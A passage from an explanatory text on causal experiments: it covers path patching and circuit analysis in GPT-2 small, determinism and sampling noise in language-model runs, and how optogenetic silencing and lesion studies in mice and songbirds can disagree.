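Pairing also helps when comparing two explanations. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. One version compensated for the missing units with learned combinations of the others, and another dropped units at random. Asiaee then swapped the values of some remaining units between two images and checked whether the simplified network gave the same answer as the full one. On the same swaps, the compensating version disagreed with the full network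 3.3 percentage points less often than the random one. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the first construction and 1.6 with betting, so the difference exceeded the margin only with betting.

The choice of interventions mattered much more than the choice of interval. A third version, which dropped the units whose values varied least, agreed with the full network 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time at a 50% chance, so the simplified network has no single fidelity figure. Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions where an explanation seems to fail, and corrects for this by weighting. In the tests, though, plain random sampling needed fewer samples at the median, both to expose a poor explanation (88 against 118) and to confirm a good one (1,217 against 3,800).

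As Asiaee acknowledges, none of this establishes that the chosen score captures the mechanism. The results also apply only to the stated prompts, so a tight interval for sentences built from a few templates is weak evidence about ordinary English.

### Effects along one route

A stored run also contains values that an experimenter on animals can never observe. Let x be the original input and x′ the counterfactual input, and let M be a mediator, an internal part on one of the routes from input to output. Write

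Y(x′, M(x))

for the outcome when every other route receives x′ but M keeps the value it would have had under x. Subtracting the unaltered outcome Y(x, M(x)) gives the direct effect defined earlier. It is one example of a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that travels along chosen routes.

*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) sets out two ways to split a total effect using such outcomes. For a single unit they are

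total = [Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))] + [Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x))],
total = [Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x′))] + [Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))].

In the first line, the direct effect comes first, while M is still at its old value, and the indirect effect follows. The second line reverses the order. The two lines give the same direct and indirect effects if the effects of the two routes add, and otherwise they usually differ. In the earlier example, where an output needed both A and its copy B, the direct and indirect effects were both 0 although the total was 1, because each was measured with the other route at its old value. If the researcher changes A first and then lets B follow, the direct effect is still 0 but the indirect effect is 1, so they add up to the total.

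No animal experiment can measure Y(x′, M(x)) directly. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that M(x) belongs to a parallel world where the same unit had the other treatment. Randomising animals into groups doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose mice never press a lever without a certain drug, and the drug always activates brain area B. Two populations of mice respond as follows.

| Population | Share of mice | Area B without the drug | Press with drug, B forced active? | Press with drug, B forced quiet? | Press with drug, B as it would be without it? |
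|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | Active | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | Half | Quiet | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Half | Active | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Half | Quiet | Yes | No | No |

An experimenter can randomly assign the drug, record area B, and force B to be active or quiet. Every such experiment gives the same result in both populations. Half the mice have an active B without the drug, half press when they have the drug and an active B, and half press when they have the drug and a quiet B. But through routes that avoid B, the drug makes every mouse press in population 1 and no mouse press in population 2 (last column).

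Statisticians usually handle this by assuming cross-world independence, which means that the outcome a unit would have under one treatment with the mediator fixed is unrelated to the value its mediator would take under the other treatment. They can then multiply the separate averages, which here gives ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, the wrong answer for both populations. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) notes that observed data carry no information about this relation. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds that no one can verify the assumption, even in principle, without relying on other assumptions that are just as problematic. Testing each mouse twice, once without the drug to record B and once with it, would require Holland's temporal stability, which here means that B's activity without the drug would not change from one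 test to the next.

With a network, cross-world independence never comes up, because both worlds are available on the same computer.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching sends the replacement value along every route out of the patched component, while path patching sends it only along routes the researcher chooses. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes.

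Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total. The running total after the first layer is f₀(x) + x, and the output is f₁ of that total plus the total itself. The input thus reaches the output by four routes. Giving each route its own copy of the input, we can write the output as

y = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

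When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test a single route, the researcher changes only its copy.

Suppose that f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input, and that the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 2. The original output is (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 12. Ordinary patching of f₀ changes both x₁ and x₃ and gives (4 + 1)² + 4 + 1 = 30, an effect of 18. Changing only x₃, the route through f₀ and then f₁, gives (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28, an effect of 16. The remaining 2 comes from the route that goes from f₀ straight to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this calculation is a deterministic version of Judea Pearl's path-specific effect.

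A real transformer has too many routes to write out in this way. To measure how one attention head affects another directly, a researcher can instead use extra runs:

1. Run both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head at its value from the counterfactual prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record what the receiving head now gets as input.
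3. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give the receiving head the recorded input. Let everything after it recompute.

The frozen heads in step 2 correspond to M(x). Freezing them prevents them from responding to the patch, which blocks every route through them.

### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known use of path patching, from 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs the two-name task that Zhang and Nanda later used. For example, if a prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to", the model should add "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For counterfactual inputs, Wang and colleagues used the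 same templates with three unrelated names.

They worked backwards from the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which later applied the method to other tasks, describes it as finding which components affect the final prediction and how earlier parts of the model affect those components.

Patching only each head's direct route to the output sharply reduced the logit difference for three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers because they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, a name mover's five most favoured outputs included the name it received more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads in the same way raised the logit difference, because they normally push the output away from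 the correct name, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

A head's query partly determines what it attends to. The query is a list of numbers that the head computes at the current position and compares with numbers computed at earlier positions. To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues patched the routes from each earlier head to the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so these heads normally reduce their attention to the repeated name.

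Four earlier heads act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and two attend to the word after it, relying on still earlier heads that record which word came before. Both pairs signal to the later heads that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested what this signal contains by patching in values from altered sentences. Changing the position of the first "John" lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The signal therefore carries mostly the position of the first "John" and little about the name itself.

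Ordinary patching could have shown that most of these heads matter, but not which of them affect which others. The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it except the MLPs with average values, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this figure compares two averages, so a circuit that does better than the full model on some sentences and worse on others could still look faithful.

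The circuit also led to a prediction. If the model finds the answer by rejecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

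Path patching can also show that an accepted account is too simple. Induction heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the standard account, they find it using an earlier head's record, at each word, of what the previous word was. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head would predict "athan". This account leaves out some routes into the two induction heads of a two-layer model, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it by feeding text from elsewhere into all of those routes. If the account were complete, this would not change the model's prediction error.

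They compared the average change with the change from replacing all the routes through those heads. The account explained only 28.2% of the heads' influence. Adding routes by which the heads receive the same words through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three words raised it to 55.2%. They then inspected the remaining failures and noticed that one of the heads also tends to repeat words that have already appeared, whatever came before them. Including routes for this behavior raised the figure to 73.5%.

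### Every component on the same run

A researcher can rerun one prompt with a different component patched each time and compare every result with the same control. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note that we can measure and manipulate all the small parts of a network with perfect precision, which we cannot do with weather, brains or economies. They argue that claims about a network's structure should therefore meet the highest standard of testing. They also point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network but lack a description that people can understand.

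Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model tends to complete with a somewhat larger number. They were looking for heads that use the number's value. Adding noise to the input of two heads lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other. But replacing the number with another number, by path patching, left the probability at 88.0% and 88.3%. These heads probably help the model detect that the input is a number, whatever its value. They then added heads to a circuit one by one, starting with the strongest. Two heads explained 72.8% of the effect on the model's prediction error, and eight explained 98.0%.

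Such a scan makes 144 comparisons, and some heads will look important by chance if the sample of prompts is small. The simplest correction, which Asiaee recommends as a minimum, is to divide the allowed risk of error by the number of components. At 2,000 prompts, this widens the fixed-sample margin only from 0.030 to 0.047.

The harder problem is redundancy, as in the OR gates described earlier. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. In a variant, a backup acts only when the first cause fails. Here, removing one cause at a time can reveal neither cause or only the first, depending on how well the backup works.

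Wang and colleagues expected that removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once would make the behaviour collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They repeated the first path-patching experiment with the name movers still removed and identified eight of these backup heads. Some had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while others had been doing something else. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model learned this because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

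Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything the model uses, then removing any set of heads K from the circuit should hurt performance as much as removing K from the whole model. With F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit and M now for the whole model, the quantity

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every K. The circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. It failed when they built K head by head to make the gap as large as possible. The worst set gave a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Many heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to contribute under the right conditions, and the sets that exposed them followed no obvious pattern.

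No one can check every K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, few enough to test, but about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Mueller recommends searching greedily, as Wang and colleagues did, and both removing and activating components. He notes that the effects of similar components often add up, so each component still has a measurable effect alone. He also notes that in 2024 no one had shown true simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Chen and colleagues reported OR gates a year later, which makes the problem harder to dismiss.

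Mueller raises a second difficulty for circuits that researchers trace step by step. Head A may affect head B, and head B may affect the answer, even though changing A leaves the answer as it was. Similarly, a hiker who ducks a rolling boulder survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but no one would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring the effect on the answer at every step.

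But a strict rule that every component must affect the answer would leave out parts of the explanation. Mueller studied how a small language model continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit included a fourth-layer feature that promotes the next item, but showed nothing feeding into it. Full access to the network let Mueller rerun the search with that feature's activity as the outcome instead of the model's answer. In the new circuit, detectors for single numbers fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for rising sequences.

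### When the arithmetic changes between runs

Exact replay requires the same input to give the same numbers, and on a shared commercial service it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model was set to always pick the highest-scoring token, which should have removed chance. The researchers still got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

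The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines found that identical requests to a language model can give different results because of how servers group them. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The number of other users therefore affects the last digits of each user's result. Usually this makes no visible difference, but occasionally two tokens are almost tied, the rounding decides between them, and the texts diverge from there. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their share of a sum in an unpredictable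 order. But the operations that a language model uses to generate text give identical results every time if the whole workload is identical.

Thinking Machines rewrote three kinds of operation so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix slowed the computation. A test on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

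In a patching study, running the control alone and then running 64 patched copies in one batch changes the arithmetic as well as the activation. The resulting error is usually tiny compared with the effect of a patch that changes an answer from Rome to Paris, but it matters more for small effects and long texts. Using the same hardware, software version and batch size for both runs removes the error in most cases. Researchers can also include an unpatched copy of the prompt in every batch as the control, because with most software a prompt's position in the batch doesn't affect its result.

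### When the text contains chance

Most chat programs choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The network's scores for the first token are still exactly repeatable, but once two runs choose different tokens, the network computes all later scores from different inputs.

One remedy is to feed the model a passage it has already written, token by token, with and without the patch, and compare the scores at each position. Both runs then process exactly the same text, but the comparison doesn't show what the patched model would have written.

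Another is to save the random numbers along with the run. A program can draw a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. If each gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution, and a text regenerated with the same noise after an intervention is called a Gumbel counterfactual.

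Suppose the logits for Rome, Paris and Milan are 2, 1 and 0, and the saved noise is 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, so the program writes "Rome". If a patch raises the logit for Paris by 0.5, its total becomes 1.9 and the program still writes "Rome". If the patch raises it by 1, the total becomes 2.4 and the program writes "Paris". With fresh noise in each run, two unpatched runs would produce different tokens 49% of the time.

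However, different ways of drawing a token can have the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities of tokens A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A program could lay these out as segments of a line from 0 to 1 and choose the segment in which a random number falls. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, the same random number selects a different token after the patch in 40% of cases. In the order A, C, B, it does so in 20%. Statements about what the patched model would have written *on this occasion* therefore depend on a convention for the noise, much as the direct effect of the drug depended on a relation that no experiment on the mice could reveal. The Gumbel convention is sensible in one respect, because if a patch raises only one token's logit, the choice either stays the same or moves to that token.

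The match also weakens as the texts diverge. After the first different token, the noise saved for the fiftieth token may apply to a sentence about something else.

The third option is to compare many continuations instead of a single pair of runs. To test whether one sentence in a model's written reasoning matters, a researcher can keep everything before it, replace the sentence, and let the model finish the text a hundred times. A hundred continuations from the original sentence serve as the control. If about half of each set reach a certain answer, the difference between the two proportions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 5,000 continuations of each kind. These are again the sample sizes needed for unpaired groups, even though the two sets share the same text up to the replaced sentence, while no two groups of animals start out identical.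 The model may also write the original sentence again a few lines later, in which case the test would understate its importance.

### When a run changes the world around it

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running programs, sending messages or browsing the web, and that reads the results before deciding what to do next. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, and in the control run it buys the last seat. In the patched run it finds the flight full and books a train instead. Holland's condition of causal transience has failed, because the purchase in the first run affected the second, and a careless observer would attribute the switch to the patch.

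When the agent works entirely inside a simulated computer, the researcher can save the computer's state and restore it before each run. This makes files and programs the same in every run, provided the researcher also resets the clock and any random numbers. Live websites, other people and other agents can still differ between runs.

A researcher can record every reply the agent receives and play the replies back in a second run with the patch applied. The comparison is exact until the patched agent makes a request that the original agent never made. The researcher then has to invent a reply or query the real website, which may have changed since the first run. To measure effects after that point, the researcher has to run many tasks in each condition, assign the patch at random and compare averages, as in animal experiments.

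## Optogenetic silencing, and why it can disagree with lesions

Most experiments on animals compare averages over many trials. Optogenetics has made these comparisons much tighter because experimenters can interleave trials with and without silencing. It has also revealed a puzzling disagreement with lesion experiments. In several well-studied cases, animals fail at a task when a brain area is briefly silenced, yet perform it well a few days after losing the same area permanently.

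### How light silences a neuron

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Excitation from other neurons makes the inside less negative, and at around −50 millivolts the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Most neurons don't respond to light, so experimenters give them the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein that sits in the cell membrane. They either inject a virus that carries the gene or breed animals that have it in a chosen type of cell.

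Some silencing opsins are pumps, such as halorhodopsin, which uses light energy to move negatively charged chloride ions into the cell. Others are channels, which open a pore that chloride flows through on its own. Papaioannou and Medini (2022), in *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, explain that pumps only make the cell more negative, while channels also make its membrane leakier, and that channels have generally been more effective.

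A small calculation shows why the leak matters. A neuron's voltage settles at an average of the voltages towards which its open channels push it, weighted by how easily current flows through each kind. Suppose the channels open at rest have a weight of 10 and push towards −70 millivolts, while excitation has a weight of 5 and pushes towards 0. The voltage is then

(10 × (−70) + 5 × 0) / 15 = −46.7 mV,

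and the neuron fires. If light opens chloride channels that have a weight of 10 and also push towards −70, the voltage becomes

(20 × (−70) + 5 × 0) / 25 = −56 mV,

and the neuron stays silent. Without excitation, the same light would leave the voltage at −70 and have no visible effect.

The indirect method puts channelrhodopsin, an excitatory opsin, into inhibitory neurons, usually those that contain the protein parvalbumin. Light makes these cells release GABA, a chemical that inhibits their neighbours. Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, point out that the light may also excite inhibitory neurons whose fibres run to other areas, so in their main experiment they silenced excitatory neurons directly. The dense wiring of the cortex can also produce unexpected effects. In an experiment described by Slonina and colleagues,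 suppressing parvalbumin cells in one layer of the cortex increased the activity of such cells in other layers.

### Checking that the light did only what it should

In a well-designed session, the trials with light come in an unpredictable order and the animal can't use the light as a cue. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) trained mice to lick when they saw a faint pattern. In the standard sessions, they turned the light on in a third of the trials, starting at a random moment between 0.3 and 3 seconds before the pattern. They also shielded the light source, shone a second light to mask it, and covered one of each mouse's eyes.

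Light can still affect an animal without silencing anything. Brain tissue absorbs light and warms up, and a change in temperature can alter how neurons fire. Experimenters therefore shine the same light on animals that lack the opsin and subtract any effect they find:

effect of silencing = (on − off, with opsin) − (on − off, without opsin).

If light lowers the success rate from 85% to 60% in mice with the opsin and from 84% to 82% in mice without it, the estimated effect of silencing is −25 − (−2) = −23 percentage points.

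Quintana and colleagues found no effect of light in four mice without an opsin (p = 0.86). They gave these mice 5 milliwatts, which was more than the 2 milliwatts they used for direct silencing but less than the maximum of 8 in their indirect experiments. With only four animals, they could have missed a small effect of heat from the light.

Recordings show whether the light silenced the neurons, and how widely. Hong and colleagues recorded 62 neurons in the barrel cortex, the part of a mouse's touch cortex that receives signals from its whiskers. The light reduced their average firing rate from 7.0 to 0.16 spikes per second, and it silenced neurons in every layer within a radius of 1 millimetre. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* (Ryan, Laughton and colleagues, 2022) gives the radius of a barrel, the patch for a single whisker,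 as about 0.15 millimetres, so the silenced circle had about 44 times the area of one barrel. Ryan and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure this spread, and that it can exceed 1 millimetre even when the spot of light is far smaller.

The opposite problem can occur in deep tissue, where light fades with depth and some neurons keep firing. Slonina and colleagues suggest that the remaining activity may be close enough to normal for other areas to respond as usual, even if it no longer carries information about the stimulus. A few remaining spikes might also be enough for a simple task. Hong and colleagues tested this and found that the amount of remaining activity did not predict how the mouse responded.

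Switching the light off can itself disturb neural activity. Neurons released from inhibition sometimes fire a burst of spikes, called rebound activity, and a chloride pump can leave so much chloride inside a cell that GABA temporarily inhibits it less. If the light is dimmed gradually, the burst is smaller. Quintana and colleagues kept the light on until the mouse's time to respond had run out, so any rebound came too late to affect that trial, though it could still affect the next one. After 40 minutes of continuous light, average activity in their recordings did not differ significantly from its earlier level (p = 0.53).

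### Why a trial without light is not a replay

Even with all these controls, trials with and without light differ in more than the light. The animal may be thirstier, less alert or less accurate than it was a minute earlier, and its neurons are in a different state when the stimulus appears.

Very small differences of this kind can grow. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) added a single spike to one neuron in the barrel cortex of rats. They estimated that this spike produced about 28 more in the neurons that receive input from that cell. Two trials that were identical except for one spike would therefore soon differ in many neurons. The researchers concluded that much of the variation in cortical activity is noise, and that the cortex probably relies on signals that persist despite it, such as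 average firing rates. Small differences can even affect behaviour, and Papaioannou and Medini cite work in which rodents could detect the stimulation of a single neuron.

An experimenter can't match two trials spike for spike, so the precision of the comparison depends on the number of trials. The mice in Quintana and colleagues' experiment completed about 375 trials in a typical session. A quarter of them showed no pattern, which leaves about 281, of which 94 had the light on. Spread over six levels of contrast, this is about 16 silenced trials per level. If the true success rate at one level is 50%, the standard error from 16 trials is

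√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125,

or 12.5 percentage points. This is why such studies fit a curve through all the levels and combine results from several animals.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not sudden silencing

More trials can make the estimate of an effect more precise, but they can't show whether the silenced area performs the function itself or only supports another area that does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested this with two learned skills that animals keep after losing a particular brain area. They silenced the areas with muscimol, a drug that acts like GABA. Their one optogenetic experiment excited neurons instead of silencing them, so the study's relevance to optogenetic silencing depends on the fact that all these methods change brain activity suddenly.

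The first skill was pressing a lever twice, usually with a gap of 700 milliseconds. Rats learn to do this with a precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier lesion experiments had shown that they can still do it 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues injected a tiny amount of muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. On alternate days they injected salt solution as a control.

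With muscimol, the rats made far fewer pairs of presses whose gap was within 20% of the target, and their paw movements became irregular. Even the rat that received the weakest dose did badly. Otchy and colleagues later destroyed this rat's motor cortex, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before. Differences between rats therefore can't explain why the drug and the lesion had different effects, at least in this animal.

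Five other rats had an excitatory opsin in their motor cortex. Neither a 50-millisecond flash nor a full second of light caused visible movement in a resting rat. But when the light came on at the first press, it disrupted the rest of the sequence. Sudden silencing and sudden excitation both impaired a skill that rats can perform without their motor cortex.

Otchy and colleagues could examine the cause more closely in zebra finches, because researchers have mapped their song circuit in detail. An area called HVC generates the timing of the song and receives excitation from a smaller area called Nif. The team destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which then went silent for a day or so. When the birds began singing again, two days after surgery, their songs were close to normal.

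Muscimol in Nif had a very different effect. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches and of adults without HVC. Leakage into HVC probably doesn't explain the effect, because the same dose injected 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact.

The next step was to record from HVC while Nif was being lost. Otchy and colleagues implanted electrodes in 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current, which succeeded in removing more than 80% of it in four of them. In these four, HVC's background activity dropped at once and then returned with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery followed a simple exponential curve, the share of the loss regained after t hours would be

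1 − e^(−t/3.4),

which is 63% after 3.4 hours and 97% after 12.

The birds began to sing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs bore no resemblance to the old ones. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal. The pattern of HVC activity during the song didn't return to within its usual daily variation until the third day. The timing of that activity recovered mostly at night, and its overall strength during the day. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif to the current, so the loss of Nif explains the change better than the current itself does.

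Otchy and colleagues used a computer model to explore how HVC could recover. They modelled it as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next, with extra excitation from Nif. Without this input, many neurons failed to reach the threshold voltage for firing, so activity passed down the chain more slowly and often stopped early. The chain worked again when each model neuron gradually adjusted its own threshold to restore its usual firing rate, a form of homeostatic regulation. The model predicted that birds would at first sing more slowly and break off early, and the birds with lesions did both. Otchy and colleagues could not rule out other mechanisms.

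They use these results to separate two roles. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and that is not available elsewhere. A permissive area must be active for the behaviour to occur, but only because other circuits have adjusted to its presence. By this definition, Nif is permissive for adult song, though it may be instructive when a young bird is learning to sing. The damage to HVC's function is an off-target effect of silencing Nif.

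Zero ablation can similarly disturb a network's later layers. But a network with frozen weights doesn't adjust its thresholds over time, so waiting would not reveal the difference.

### Recovery that depends on practice

The argument that Nif is permissive depends on recovery without practice, because an animal that practises may learn to solve the task with another circuit. Hong and colleagues trained mice to hold down a lever and release it when a single whisker touched a pole. They could control practice more strictly than Otchy and colleagues could.

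Silencing the barrel cortex impaired detection in ten mice, though they still did better than chance. Light had no such effect in seven mice without the opsin. Silencing impaired detection partly because the mice moved their whiskers less vigorously and missed the pole more often. They also needed a stronger touch before they responded.

Next, Hong and colleagues removed the barrel cortex on the side that receives signals from the whisker in 11 mice. The mice did badly the next day but had fully recovered by the second session. Their scores jumped between sessions instead of climbing gradually within them, which looks more like a disrupted circuit regaining its function than relearning. Eight other mice rested for three days before their first test. They still did badly in that session and recovered over the next few, so recovery depended on renewed experience with the task and not on time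 alone.

Hong and colleagues ask whether the songbirds also needed practice, even if only unsuccessful attempts at singing. The birds with electrical lesions did sing during their recovery. But the birds with lesions on both sides sang almost normally on the first day they sang at all, which is hard to explain by practice. The two recoveries may be of different kinds.

Mice can also learn the pole task without the barrel cortex. Five of 14 mice with lesions failed to learn it, compared with 6 of 17 intact mice. Additional damage to the striatum, a deeper structure that also receives signals from the whiskers, prevented recovery in trained mice. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the barrel cortex is one of several routes by which a mouse can detect touch, or whether its sudden loss disrupts the structures that normally detect touch.

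A harder task gives a different result. Ryan and colleagues trained mice to judge where a pole was, not just whether it was there. Shortly before a session, they used a laser to destroy one or two barrels, containing about 12,000 neurons. On trials where the whisker touched the pole, accuracy in seven mice fell from 74.4% to 62.4%, and was 60.3% two days later. Similar damage to visual areas had no effect in five mice, and whisker movements did not change.

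When Ryan and colleagues then moved the pole's far positions out of reach, so that the same mice only had to detect it, accuracy rose to 88.9%. In seven other mice, trained only on detection, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.5% after a lesion and soon recovered. Ryan and colleagues describe the impairment in judging location as permanent, but they followed it for only three sessions. Still, the same small lesion had a lasting effect on one touch task and a brief effect on another, so "the role of the barrel cortex in touch" is too broad a description.

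The animal may also be solving the task in a way the experimenter didn't intend. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* describes a first version of the task in which mice had to tell sandpapers apart. Plucking their whiskers made no difference, because the mice were using smell. When the task used openings of different widths instead, the mice needed both their whiskers and their barrel cortex.

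Neither method is therefore the standard for correcting the other. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of optogenetics in mice, attributes some disagreements about motor cortex to the limits of lesion and drug studies, in which other areas may take over the lost function. Otchy and colleagues attribute the disagreements they found to silencing. Differences in how long the loss lasts can't explain every disagreement. Quintana and colleagues describe mice that recovered their ability to tell tones apart within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but did not recover it during optogenetic silencing that lasted just as long.

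### Brief and prolonged silencing of the hippocampus

Optogenetics lets an experimenter vary how long silencing lasts without changing the method or target. An early example comes from research on the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. A rat that has received electric shocks in a cage freezes when it is put back there later. *Catching the engram* (Sakaguchi and Hayashi, 2012) describes an experiment in which rats lost this memory if researchers damaged the hippocampus one day after training, but kept it if the damage came 28 days after. Researchers usually concluded that old memories no longer depend on the hippocampus.

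Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011) questioned this in *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories*. Weeks after training, they used light to silence excitatory neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, only while mice were in the cage where they had received shocks. The mice froze much less, which suggested that silencing had impaired their memory of the cage. When the researchers began silencing the same cells half an hour before the test and continued through it, the mice remembered the cage.

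Goshen and colleagues concluded that mice normally use the hippocampus to recall even old memories, but can switch to other structures if it stays silent for long enough. This would also explain why experiments with drugs and lesions had missed the hippocampus's contribution, since both leave time for the switch. The songbird results suggest another explanation. If the hippocampus is only permissive for old memories, its sudden loss could disrupt the areas that hold them, and half an hour might be enough for those areas to recover. Both explanations fit the results at the two durations, so those results alone can't show which is right.

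Later results have not settled the role of the hippocampus. Park and Kaang (2026), in *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, cite findings that lesions made more than a week after training left fear memories intact, and findings that other lesions impaired both recent and old ones. They also cite an experiment in which optogenetic inhibition of CA1 impaired memories more than six months old. They favour the view that the hippocampus remains involved in recalling old memories, along with the cortex.

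### A three-stage test in the visual cortex

Quintana and colleagues added a stage that can help tell these explanations apart. After an animal has recovered during prolonged silencing, they return to brief silencing and see whether the original impairment comes back.

They worked on the primary visual cortex, or V1, where they had found the usual conflict between silencing and lesions. After losing V1 on one side, seven mice needed much higher contrast to see a pattern. They recovered substantially over the next week, but not completely. The lesions had also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that supplies V1, and this damage might have caused the lasting impairment. Briefly silencing V1 in ten other mice impaired them severely each time.

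The main experiment used 13 mice with a silencing chloride channel in V1. It had three stages. On the transition day between stages, half of the session followed the old schedule and half followed the new one.

1. **Intermittent silencing:** six daily sessions, with about 2 seconds of light in a third of the trials.
2. **Persistent silencing:** six sessions with the light on throughout, for 57 minutes on average. V1 worked normally between sessions.
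3. **Intermittent silencing again:** the same schedule as at the start. Quintana and colleagues analysed four of the six sessions, because some mice had seen the wrong contrasts in the last two.

They measured the detection threshold, the contrast at which a mouse's licking rate is halfway between its rate with no pattern and its best rate. The possible explanations predict different results for the last stage.

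| Explanation | Persistent silencing | Return to intermittent silencing |
|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and the area that does the work adjusts to its absence | The mouse recovers | Little or no impairment, because the other area no longer depends on V1 |
| The mouse permanently relearns the task with other circuits | The mouse recovers | Little or no impairment |
| V1 normally supplies the information, and other circuits replace it only while it is unavailable | The mouse recovers | The impairment returns |

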